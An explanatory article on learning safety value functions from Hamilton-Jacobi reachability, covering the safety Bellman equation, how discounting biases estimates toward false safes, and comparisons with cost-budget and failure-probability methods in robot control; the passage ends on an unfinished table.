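# Learning safety value functions with reachability costs inside learned world models

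## What is a safety value function?

A safety value function gives, for each state of a system, the lowest safety margin that will ever occur from there on if the controller acts as safely as it can. If the value is positive, the controller can avoid failure forever, and if it is negative, failure will come whatever the controller does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that engineers have applied to problems such as keeping aircraft apart. Since 2025, robotics researchers have also been learning safety value functions inside world models, neural networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. This lets them deal with failures that nobody has a formula for, such as a robot arm spilling an open bag of sweets.

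### States, actions and ordinary values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give good results. A *state*, s, is the set of quantities that describes the situation at one moment. For a car on a straight road, the state may need to include only the car's speed and its distance from whatever is ahead. An *action*, a, is something the controller can set, such as the pressure on the brake. The *dynamics*, f, give the next state, f(s, a), that follows from taking action a in state s. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

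After each action the program receives a reward. The ordinary value of a state is the sum of the rewards that a policy will collect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If chance plays a part, the value is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes. The first term is the current reward, and the remaining terms add up to γ times the value of the next state. A recursion like this is called a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It lets a program improve its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the next, without waiting to see how the whole trajectory ends.

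A sum of payoffs works well for goals like finishing quickly or saving fuel, but poorly for safety, because an hour of good driving does not cancel out a crash at the end. In *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) called payoffs that add up over time "unsuitable for reasoning about safety" and showed how to run reinforcement-learning algorithms on the minimum payoff over time instead.

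### From the margin to the safety value

A safety value function starts from a *failure set*, the states that already count as failures, such as the car touching the wall or the sweets being on the table. A *margin function*, ℓ, gives each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. A common choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest failure for states outside the set and minus the distance to the nearest non-failure state for those inside. Other functions work as long as the sign is right. For example, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) has a simulated car avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, and uses the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 0.25. This is not a distance in metres, but it changes sign exactly at the obstacle's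 edge.

The margin describes only the present. The *safety value function* extends it over the whole future. Take a state s, try every possible policy from there, note the lowest margin that each policy ever meets, and keep the best of these:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the same definition but uses a supremum and an infimum, in case no single policy attains the best value or no single moment attains the worst.

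States with a negative V make up the *unsafe set*, from which no policy can prevent failure. All other states make up the *safe set*. The unsafe set contains the failure set and is usually larger. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which is already unsafe even though it hasn't collided with anything. They also point out that it is easy to find some set of states in which a robot can remain without failing. In a static environment, for example, a robot that never moves will never hit anything. It is harder to find the largest such set, which leaves the robot free to do its job. The safe set given by the sign of V is that largest set.

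As it stands, the definition is of little use for computing anything, because it involves every policy and an endless future. The way round this is to split "the lowest margin from now on" into now and later. For any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

min(ℓ(s₀), ℓ(s₁), ℓ(s₂), …) = min{ ℓ(s₀), min(ℓ(s₁), ℓ(s₂), …) }

The controller can do nothing about ℓ(s₀), since the system is already in that state. It can influence only the second part, first by choosing an action and then by acting as safely as possible from the next state onwards. The best it can achieve from the next state is, by definition, the safety value of that state. So

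V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

This is the *safety Bellman equation*, which has the same form as the ordinary recursion but with a minimum in place of the plus sign. Learning algorithms mostly use a version with a discount factor, because repeated updates with the plain equation may not settle on one answer. The equation also yields a *safety policy*, which picks the action in each state that leads to the next state with the highest V. Under this policy, the value never falls from one step to the next, because V(s) is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is the value of the next state. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

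Some papers use the opposite signs. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), uses positive values for violations, so minima become maxima and the controller tries to lower the value. The mathematics is the same, but readers have to convert the formulas to compare them across papers.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is 8 m from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. The margin ℓ is the distance to the wall, so ℓ = +8 regardless of the car's speed. A car at speed v with braking power b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The controller's best option is to brake fully at once, but the car would still come to rest 2 m past the face of the wall, so its safety value is 8 − 10 = −2.

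A real car would of course hit the wall instead of ending up inside it, in this case at about 4.5 m/s. The calculation treats the wall as a line on the road that the car can cross, so that the margin can go on falling below zero and show how badly the attempt fell short. With full braking and steps of one second, the numbers run as follows:

| Time | Speed | Margin ℓ | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|
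| 0 s | 10 m/s | +8 m | −2 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s | +0.5 m | −2 m |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | −2 m | −2 m |

The margin stays positive for more than a second, but the value is negative from the start. Each row also satisfies the safety Bellman equation. In the first row, braking leads to a state with value −2, while coasting for a second would lead to one with value −12 (2 m past the line and still moving at 10 m/s). Braking is the best action, so the value in the first row is −2, the smaller of the current margin (+8) and the value after braking (−2).

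For this car, the safety value function is V = distance − v²/10. At 10 m/s, the boundary between the safe and unsafe sets is 10 m from the wall. At a distance of 8 m, the boundary is at a speed of just under 9 m/s. Most systems don't have a formula like this, so we have to compute the value numerically.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and its grids

The theory grew out of the study of pursuit games. Rufus Isaacs, who worked with Bellman at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, distinguished between games of kind, which one side wins or loses, and games of degree, in which the players compete over a quantity. As Hsu and colleagues recount, he showed that a game of kind can always be recast as a game of degree. For example, a chase can be recast as a contest over the closest distance between pursuer and evader, and good play in the contest is also good play in the chase. In the same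 way, the safety value measures how close a system will come to failure, and its sign shows whether the system will fail.

The opponent in these games lives on as the *disturbance*, d, which covers wind, worn parts, errors in the model or another vehicle. Control theorists usually assume the worst about it, and the equation gains one more minimum:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

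If the road in front of the wall might be wet, for instance, and the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the stopping distance from 10 m/s grows to 12.5 m. A car 11 m from the wall then has a value of −1.5, instead of the +1 calculated for a dry road. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), the disturbance is a second aircraft. The failure set contains every state where the two planes are within five miles of each other horizontally, the minimum separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration prescribes. The first plane has to plan as if the second were trying to get closer.

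In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the set of states from which the opponent can force a failure is the region where the solution of an equation of this kind is below zero, and they based an algorithm on the proof. Programs of this kind lay a grid over the state space and store one value at each grid point. They start with V = ℓ everywhere, which is correct for a horizon of zero, and work backwards in time. On each pass, they find the best action against the worst disturbance at every grid point and update the value, never letting it increase. Each pass extends the horizon by one time step, and the passes continue until the values stop changing. For the car at 8 m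 and 10 m/s, with one-second steps, the stored value would go from 8 to 0.5 to −2 and then remain at −2.

The method is accurate and can handle complicated dynamics and failure sets of any shape, but it becomes impractical with many state variables because the number of grid points grows exponentially with them. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes what is probably the fastest solver of this kind so far. On a workstation graphics card, it solves a problem with three state variables and 51 points per axis in about 9 milliseconds. With four variables, the grid has 6.8 million cells and a solution takes 0.22 seconds. Earlier work typically needed minutes to hours per case. The number of grid points still grows exponentially, however, and Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that "we only move the constants". At the same resolution, a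 grid for six variables would have about 17.6 billion cells. Storing one four-byte number per cell would take about 70 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the card they used.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five continuous state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put it at six. Some systems can exceed this limit because they split into loosely connected parts, as Bansal and colleagues show with a ten-variable quadrotor model. A more general approach is to replace the grid with a neural network trained to approximate V, which Fisac and colleagues did for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Unlike the grid solver, a trained network gives no assurance that its answer is nearly right.

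### World models and safety filters

Adding state variables alone does not help with the bag of sweets, because nobody can say which variables matter or write down how they change, and the robot has only camera images and the readings of its own joints. A *world model* is a learned model for such cases. Its two main parts are an encoder, which compresses observations into a compact *latent state*, z, and a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes such models as internal simulators. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to anything from latent dynamics models to video predictors. The survey itself reserves it for models whose predictions feed into control, planning, evaluation or similar uses, which excludes models that only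 produce plausible video.

A program can use a world model to generate experience without acting in the real environment. It encodes a real observation, picks an action, lets the model predict the next latent state, and repeats the process from there. The result is an *imagined rollout*. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known example, DreamerV3, whose policy and value function learn from imagined rollouts. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. DreamerV3 adds up rewards. Nakamura and colleagues replaced the sum with the safety Bellman equation and used a learned classifier of latent states as the margin function, so that the robot could learn which movements end in a spill without spilling many more bags. They could not have used a grid, because the latent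 state in one of their experiments had 544 dimensions, and even two grid points per axis would give a number of cells with 164 digits.

A safety value is usually used to run a *safety filter*, a rule that lets a task policy act freely and overrides it when failure is near. In the simplest design, the task policy stays in control while V is positive, and the safety policy takes over otherwise. At 10 m/s, the car's driver could do anything until the wall was 10 m away, when the brakes would come on. Hsu and colleagues show in their review of safety filters that if V is exact, a filter can allow every action that keeps the system in the safe set and block the rest, and its designer does not need to know the task. A learned V is never exact, so Tabbara and colleagues allow an action only if its estimated value is above a small positive threshold. With a threshold of 1 m, the car would start braking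 11 m from the wall.

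## What does the discount factor do?

The discount factor, γ, makes the safety Bellman equation usable for learning, but it also makes the learned values too optimistic. With γ below 1, repeated updates converge to the same value function from any starting guess. But discounting also makes a failure count for less the further away it is, so a state from which a crash is certain can still have a positive value. How much this matters depends on γ, the size of the margins, and how long a failure takes to happen once it is unavoidable.

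### Why the plain recursion fails as a learning rule

A learning program starts from a guess at V. It then repeatedly replaces its estimate for each state with the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) ← min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Repeating the update doesn't reach the correct V from every starting guess, because the update also leaves some incorrect functions unchanged. Suppose the margin never falls below −20 m, and the program starts with a guess of −50 m for every state. The update compares ℓ(s), which is at least −20 m, with the value of the best next state, which is −50 m, and keeps the lower value, −50 m. The guess never changes, so even a car parked in an empty field counts as unsafe. The update also leaves any other constant below the lowest margin unchanged, as Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi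 Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

Errors about a single state can persist in the same way. A car parked 8 m from a wall with its handbrake on stays in the same state, so its true safety value is +8. If the program's estimate is −3, the update gives min{8, −3} = −3 every time. The update does correct an estimate that is too high, such as 12, because min{8, 12} = 8.

The false solutions of the plain equation all err on this low side. For any solution, a policy can always choose the action leading to the next state with the highest value. Along the resulting path, the values never fall, as with the true values under the safety policy, and the margin at each step is at least as high as the value there. The margin therefore never drops below the starting value. The true safety value is the best any policy can achieve, so it must be at least as high as the starting value.

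Grid solvers avoid the problem because they start from V = ℓ, which is never below the true value. Akametalu and colleagues note that the plain recursion needs a specific starting point like this one. With a neural network, training on one state also changes the estimates for others, so some may fall below the true value, and the plain update can't reliably raise them again.

### The discounted equation

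Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 by mixing some of the current margin into every update:

V(s) = (1−γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

This is the *discounted safety Bellman equation*. The first term is the instantaneous margin, with weight 1−γ, and the second is the right-hand side of the plain equation, with weight γ. At γ = 0, the value is the instantaneous margin and doesn't depend on the future. At γ = 1, the equation reduces to the plain one.

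For the parked car, the mixture is enough to correct the estimate. With γ = 0.9, an estimate of −3 becomes 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.9, then −0.91, and keeps rising toward +8. The error starts at 11 and shrinks by a tenth with each update. This works because every update includes the current margin, which is known exactly.

Fisac and colleagues checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions. The equation is still in use. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge the safety of a policy while the policy learns a task. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a discounted reachability update to recordings of extreme driving in a real vehicle to estimate the states from which the car can still get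 around a sudden obstacle.

### Why it has only one solution

For the proof, let V and W be any two guesses, and let D be the largest difference between them at any state. We apply the discounted update to both and compare the results at some state s.

The term (1−γ)ℓ(s) is the same in both results, so it cancels. That leaves the values of the best next state, which differ by at most D. If V's favourite action leads to a state worth x, then W puts that state at x − D or more, so W's best option is at most D worse than V's. The same holds with V and W exchanged. Taking the minimum with ℓ(s) can't push two numbers further apart:

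| min{ℓ, x} − min{ℓ, y} | ≤ | x − y |

Finally, the factor γ shrinks whatever difference is left. So at every state,

| new V(s) − new W(s) | ≤ γD

An update with this property is a *contraction*. It can't have two different solutions. If it did, and their largest difference were D, the update would leave both unchanged, so D would be no larger than γD, which is possible only if D is zero. Each update also brings any guess closer to the solution. If the first guess is wrong by at most D, the error after n updates is at most γⁿD. With γ = 1, the same argument shows only that the difference doesn't grow. For example, the constant guesses −50 and −60 stay 10 apart permanently.

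The argument still holds with a worst-case disturbance, which Akametalu and colleagues show doesn't widen the gap between two value functions. Rao and colleagues prove the contraction for a fixed policy when the next state is partly random, since averaging can't widen the gap either.

One practical benefit is that the computation can start from any initial values, including the solution to a similar problem. Akametalu and colleagues tested this with an earlier discounted formula that is also a contraction. They used a 161 by 161 grid to model an object with a position, a speed and limited acceleration. Starting from zero everywhere gave the same values as starting from the margins, to within 0.0003. However, convergence is slow when γ is close to 1, which is why Hsu and colleagues sometimes raised γ from 0.8 to 0.999999 during training for reach-avoid problems.

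### A chance of stopping at every step

Fisac, Hsu and their co-authors all interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If the episode ends now, which happens with probability 1−γ, the score is the current margin. If it continues, the score is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state. The weights in the equation are these two probabilities.

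Hsu and colleagues show that discounting in ordinary reinforcement learning has the same reading. The recursion V = r + γV(next) can be written as

V = (1−γ) r + γ (r + V(next))

The discount factor γ can be treated as the probability that an episode continues after each step. The program always collects the current reward r, but it collects later rewards only if the episode continues. On average, an episode lasts another γ/(1−γ) steps, which is 9 steps at γ = 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 9,999 at 0.9999. A failure k steps ahead happens only if the episode gets that far, which has probability γᵏ.

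It would be easy to conclude that the discounted value is the average of the worst margin met before a random stop. This is close, but not quite right. Writing out the recursion for a fixed sequence of margins shows the difference:

V = (1−γ) ℓ₀ + γ min{ ℓ₀, (1−γ) ℓ₁ + γ min{ ℓ₁, … } }

Each minimum compares the current margin with a value already averaged over the later stopping times. To get the average worst margin, we would have to take the minimum for each stopping time and then average the results.

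Suppose a car passes a lorry with 1 m to spare, has 5 m of room one step later, and then hits a barrier, where its margin is −1 from then on. With γ = 0.5, the episode stops beside the lorry with probability 1/2 and in the open stretch with probability 1/4, and the worst margin so far is +1 in both cases. With the remaining probability of 1/4, the car reaches the barrier and the worst margin is −1. The average worst margin is 0.5.

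The recursion gives a different result. At the barrier the value is −1. In the open stretch it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = +2. Beside the lorry it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × min{1, 2} = +1, the same as it would be without the barrier. The 5 m margin in the open stretch has cancelled out the crash, just as good rewards cancel out bad ones in a sum. At γ = 0.9 the crash does make the value beside the lorry negative, but the recursion gives −0.26, while the average worst margin is −0.62.

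The smaller of ℓ₀ and an average is never less than the result of taking the smaller of ℓ₀ and each value and then averaging, so the recursion gives at least the average worst margin. The two are equal if the margin never rises along the way, as when a car brakes in front of a wall. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by reversing the order. It first takes the worst margin over a stretch of random length, then averages over the lengths.

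### Why the errors are on the unsafe side

The discounted value is never lower than the true safety value. Start with the true V and apply the discounted update to it once. The minimum in the second term is then just V(s), by the plain equation, so the result is

(1−γ) ℓ(s) + γ V(s)

The true value never exceeds the current margin, so this mixture is at least V(s). The first update therefore raises the value or leaves it unchanged at every state. The update consists only of maxima, minima and sums with positive weights, so higher inputs can't produce lower outputs, and no later update can lower the value. The updates converge to the discounted value, which is therefore also at least V(s).

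Almost the same argument shows that increasing γ never increases the value. A larger γ moves weight from the margin to the minimum, which is never larger than the margin. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value at each state decreases to the true value.

The braking car from the first section, with margins of 8, 0.5 and −2 at one-second intervals, has a true safety value of −2. The discounted value is −1.88 at γ = 0.99 and about −0.8 at γ = 0.9, so it still has the correct sign. At γ = 0.5, however, it is +3.6. For any γ below about 0.83, the discounted value is positive, which indicates that the car is safe even though it will hit the wall.

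Such a mistake is a *false safe*, an unsafe state judged safe. Discounting alone cannot cause the opposite mistake, a *false unsafe*, so the set of states with a non-negative discounted value contains the whole safe set and usually some unsafe states. For a safety filter, a false safe is worse than a false unsafe because it can let the robot crash rather than just restrict it unnecessarily.

The direction of the error depends on whether stopping early counts for or against the robot. Hsu and colleagues proved that discounting makes their estimates too cautious in reach-avoid problems, where a robot has to reach a target without failing on the way. If an episode stops before the robot reaches the target, the robot hasn't succeeded, so the chance of an early stop counts against it. In a pure safety problem, an early stop leaves out any failure that would have happened later, so discounting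 makes the estimates too optimistic.

The contraction needs γ below 1, but the value is accurate only as γ approaches 1, a conflict that Chen and colleagues describe as a coupling of stability and accuracy. Rao and colleagues likewise identify the states with non-negative value as the safe set only in that limit.

### How far ahead a failure shows

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure k steps from now, and −1 from then on. The true safety value is −1 throughout.

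To find the discounted value, work backwards. At the failure it is −1. One step earlier it is (1−γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ. One step before that it is (1−γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ². The pattern continues, and k steps before the failure

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

This value is negative only if γᵏ is greater than one half, meaning the episode is more likely than not to last until the failure. At γ = 0.9, the failure must be within about 7 steps. When the failure is 50 steps away, the value is +0.99, almost the same as for a state that is safe forever.

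Larger margins make things worse. If the margin before the failure is m instead of 1, the formula becomes

V = m − (m+1) γᵏ

and the sign turns negative only when k is less than ln((m+1)/m) / ln(1/γ). The table gives this limit in steps.

| Discount factor γ | Limit with margin 1 | Limit with margin 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 95 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 953 |

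With a margin of 10 and γ = 0.9, the value is still +0.1 one step before the failure, so there is no warning.

Changing the units doesn't help, because only the ratio between the margin before the failure and the depth of the failure matters. The shape of the margin function does matter with discounting. A function that grows quickly in safe areas and stays shallow in the failure set shortens the warning, whereas without discounting any function with the right sign at each state gives the right safe set. For example, Nakamura and colleagues used a squared-distance margin for a round obstacle, which is +3.75 two metres from the obstacle's centre and −0.25 at the centre. The signed distances at those points would be +1.5 and −0.5. If the margin jumped from its value at the first point to its value at the second, the limit at γ = 0.99 would be about 6 steps with the squared distance and 29 with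 the signed distance.

One way to keep a large clearance from outweighing a later collision is to cap the margin. For a humanoid robot that has to avoid moving balls, Chen and colleagues use a clearance term that never exceeds +1, however far away the ball is, and a contact term that drops to −1 when a ball hits the robot (with the signs converted).

The limits are in steps, so the warning in seconds also depends on how often the controller acts. At γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1, a robot that makes ten decisions a second gets about 7 seconds of warning. At a hundred decisions a second, it gets about 0.7 seconds, and γ would have to rise to about 0.999 to restore the 7 seconds.

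In the example, failure is already unavoidable, so even the longest warning comes too late to prevent it. To prevent failure, a filter needs a low value for every state just beyond the point of no return, so that it can keep the robot out of those states. The discounted value is low there only if failure follows soon after that point, as it does for the car in front of the wall.

Suppose a drone is flying away from its only charger, and its margin is +1 until it comes down with an empty battery and −1 afterwards. If it passes the point of no return ten minutes before it comes down, that is 6,000 steps at ten steps a second. With γ = 0.9999, the value at that point is about −0.1, and the filter can turn the drone back in time. With γ = 0.999, the value there is +0.995 and doesn't turn negative until 69 seconds before the drone comes down, long after it could have returned.

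Discounting can also change which action looks best. For example, a robot might reach a fork where one corridor leaves it a margin of 0.2 forever and the other leaves it a margin of 1 for 100 steps, then leads to an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1. The true safety values are +0.2 and −1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values are +0.2 and +0.27, so a policy that picks the highest value will take the corridor that ends in failure.

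Chen and colleagues used the discounted equation to train neural networks to predict whether a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid under a given policy would lose its balance or, in one of the three tasks, collide with a moving obstacle. During training, γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. The networks gave only about 22% of the possible warning time in each task and classified as safe between 49% and 60% of the states that led to failure. Networks trained on much longer stretches of each trajectory gave at least 97% of the possible warning time.

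These results don't show how much of the shortfall is due to γ. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to one-step updates, which carry information about a failure back through the trajectory very slowly. Their own method does about as badly in simulation when they restrict it to one step, and they describe that variant as undiscounted. But at their default setting, the variant ignores the next state's value with probability 0.01 and uses only the current margin. That makes it identical to the discounted equation with γ = 0.99, so the comparison can't separate the effect of slow updates from that of discounting.

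### Using a threshold to lengthen the warning

If a filter takes over at a positive threshold ε instead of at zero, the warning in the example with a margin of 1 begins when

k ≤ ln(2/(1−ε)) / ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 doubles the warning from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 0.9 extends the warning to 298 steps. With a margin of 10, the threshold must be 4.5 to give 69 steps of warning.

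It is even possible to choose a threshold that catches every doomed state within a chosen horizon. Suppose the margin never exceeds M, and consider a state from which failure will come within K steps whatever the controller does. At best, the margin stays at M until just before the failure, so the discounted value is below

M (1 − γᴷ)

A filter with this threshold treats all such states as unsafe. Akametalu and colleagues derive a threshold of the same form for their discounted formula. In their example with a moving object, the edge of the true safe set lay between the boundaries drawn at zero and at the higher threshold. These two boundaries were closer together when discounting was weaker.

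A threshold can restrict a robot more than safety requires. A robot that could drive along a corridor forever with a margin of 0.4 is safe, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 will keep it out. Stronger discounting requires a higher threshold, so the filter wrongly rejects more safe states. With M = 1 and a horizon of 100 steps, the threshold that catches every doomed state is 0.63 at γ = 0.99, which rules out most of the range of possible margins, but only 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

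## How does this differ from adding up costs or predicting the chance of failure?

Some safe reinforcement learning methods add up a cost for every unsafe step and keep the total within a limit, and others train a network to predict the chance of failure. Like most work in the field, these methods don't use safety margins or take their minimum over time. If all failures count equally and each one ends the episode, these methods and the discounted safety value all compute the same quantity on different scales. They compute different quantities when some failures are worse than others, or when the system can continue after a failure.

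### Costs under a budget

The usual setting of reinforcement learning is a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some chance involved. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost, c, for each step, often 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The policy has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average discounted cost within a budget, b:

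maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

Here E stands for the average over possible outcomes. Many algorithms combine the two sums into one objective by putting a price, λ, on the cost:

reward sum − λ × (cost sum − b)

The weight on the cost is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward to subtract for a failure.

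*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea inside a world model. It extends DreamerV3 so that the model predicts a cost as well as a reward for each latent state, and it trains a second critic to estimate future costs. One variant trains a policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, with γ = 0.997, and the critics estimate what happens after the rollout ends. On five camera-based navigation tasks, this variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a cost budget, while its costs were 94.3% lower. Huang and colleagues also compared it with the original DreamerV3, which ignores costs, on two driving tasks:

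| Task | Reward, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing (cost for skidding) | 775 | 763 | 580 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (cost for hitting barriers) | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

Avoiding almost all skids took less than 2% of the reward, and avoiding almost all collisions took about a fifth.

For the camera-based tasks, Huang and colleagues set the budget at 2, below the usual 25 but above zero. A learned cost model makes small errors, so it predicts a slightly positive cost even for a safe state. With a budget of zero, the variant that plans its actions online might reject every plan it considers. The variant with a trained policy worked with a zero budget on some tasks but needed more data.

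### Failures that fit within a budget

A positive budget permits some failures by design, and it limits only the average cost. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle. If it has no contact on 49 runs out of 50 and spends 100 steps against a wall on the remaining run, its average undiscounted cost per run is 2, which is within SafeDreamer's budget.

Discounting can also hide failures that are far in the future. At γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 300 steps and ends the episode adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, to the discounted cost, the same as a 5% chance of crashing immediately. With a budget of 0.1, a policy that always crashed could still meet the constraint if the crash came at least 230 steps after the start. At SafeDreamer's γ of 0.997, the crash 300 steps away would add 0.41. If the episode continued after the crash, with a cost of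 1 at every step, the total at γ = 0.99 would be 4.9 instead of 0.05.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an expected sum spreads the danger of one state over the whole trajectory. Summing can also make the worse of two accidents look better. If the cost is the depth of the violation, scraping a kerb at a depth of 0.1 for 20 steps adds up to 2, while a single step at a depth of 1.5 adds up to 1.5. The safety value is −0.1 for the scrape and −1.5 for the deeper violation, so it ranks the scrape as safer.

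In principle, a budget of zero would solve most of this. Costs are never negative, so the cost sum from a state is zero if and only if the policy never violates a constraint from there, as Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But when they gave a standard multiplier method a budget of zero, its policies had few violations and earned almost no reward. One likely reason is that the cost sum can never fall below zero, so each violation during training raises λ, the weight on cost, and nothing lowers it again.

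Methods with cost constraints can be unreliable when no violation is acceptable. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested two of them, SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, on simulated vehicles given a path that deliberately left the permitted area, so that good tracking conflicted with safety. The policies completed 30.0% and 64.2% of episodes without a violation in a lane-keeping task, and 58.6% and 70.0% in a quadrotor task. The paper's own method, which uses a known model of the dynamics to move each action into a certified safe set, reached 100% in both tasks. A large fixed penalty for violations also reached 100% in lane-keeping and 99.9% with the quadrotor, so adding up penalties can produce safe behaviour. However, the penalty made the policy much more cautious in lane-keeping, where its sideways tracking error was 1.11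 m, about twice the certified method's 0.53 m.

### Predicting the chance of failure

A critic can instead estimate how likely a failure is. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method called SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. Its critic, Q(s, a), scores the result of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The training target is

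c + (1−c) γ Q(next state, next action)

where c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. In a failure state the target is 1, and the factor 1−c removes everything that comes later, so each trajectory can fail only once. In any other state, the target is γ times the estimate for the next step.

Without discounting, Q would be the probability of ever failing. Discounting weights a failure T steps away by γᵀ, so Q is the probability of failing before the episode randomly stops.

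SQRL trains the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable. While the robot then learns a harder task, SQRL uses the critic to block any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and a robot trained without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with random disturbances, the threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. The agent crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits when the threshold was 0.2, and took the long way round when it was 0.05.

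The SQRL critic judges an action by what its own policy will do next, while the safety value assumes the best possible actions from then on. If the policy is reckless, even a careful first step can look dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on trajectories from policies that already avoid actions with a high predicted risk. Nakamura and colleagues go further when they train an SQRL critic in their world model, and use a policy that always picks the least risky action. (Their latent safety filter did better in a block-lifting task.)

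### Why a two-valued margin gives the same answer

Suppose the margin ℓ is −1 in the failure set and +1 everywhere else. Let P(s) be the discounted failure probability when the controller always picks the least risky action:

P(s) = c + (1−c) γ min over actions a of P(f(s, a))

The discounted safety value is then

V(s) = 1 − 2P(s)

To check this, we substitute 1 − 2P for V on the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation. Let m be the lowest P among the possible next states, so the best next state has value 1 − 2m. Since m lies between 0 and 1, this value lies between −1 and +1.

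Outside the failure set, ℓ = 1 and P(s) = γm, so the right-hand side is

(1−γ) × 1 + γ min{1, 1 − 2m} = 1 − γ + γ(1 − 2m) = 1 − 2γm = 1 − 2P(s)

Inside the failure set, ℓ = −1 and P(s) = 1, so it is

(1−γ) × (−1) + γ min{−1, 1 − 2m} = −1 = 1 − 2P(s)

The function 1 − 2P therefore solves the equation at every state. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so V = 1 − 2P. The result also holds when the next state is partly random, because the average of 1 − 2P is 1 minus twice the average of P. The survey by Ganai and colleagues contains a closely related observation. If a cost of 0 or 1 replaces the margin, the discounted equation reduces to taking the larger of the current cost and γ times the lowest value among the next states, which is another form of the equation for P.

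A failure that is certain to happen in 300 steps thus has P = 0.05 and V = +0.90 at γ = 0.99. Replacing a cost sum with a discounted safety value doesn't by itself reveal a distant failure. If failure ends the episode and has a cost of 1, the discounted cost sum equals P, so it is also 0.05.

The identity also converts a risk threshold of ρ into a safety-value threshold of 1 − 2ρ. The last column shows how many steps before an inevitable failure each threshold is crossed at γ = 0.99.

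| Risk threshold | Equivalent safety value | Warning in steps |
|---|---|---|
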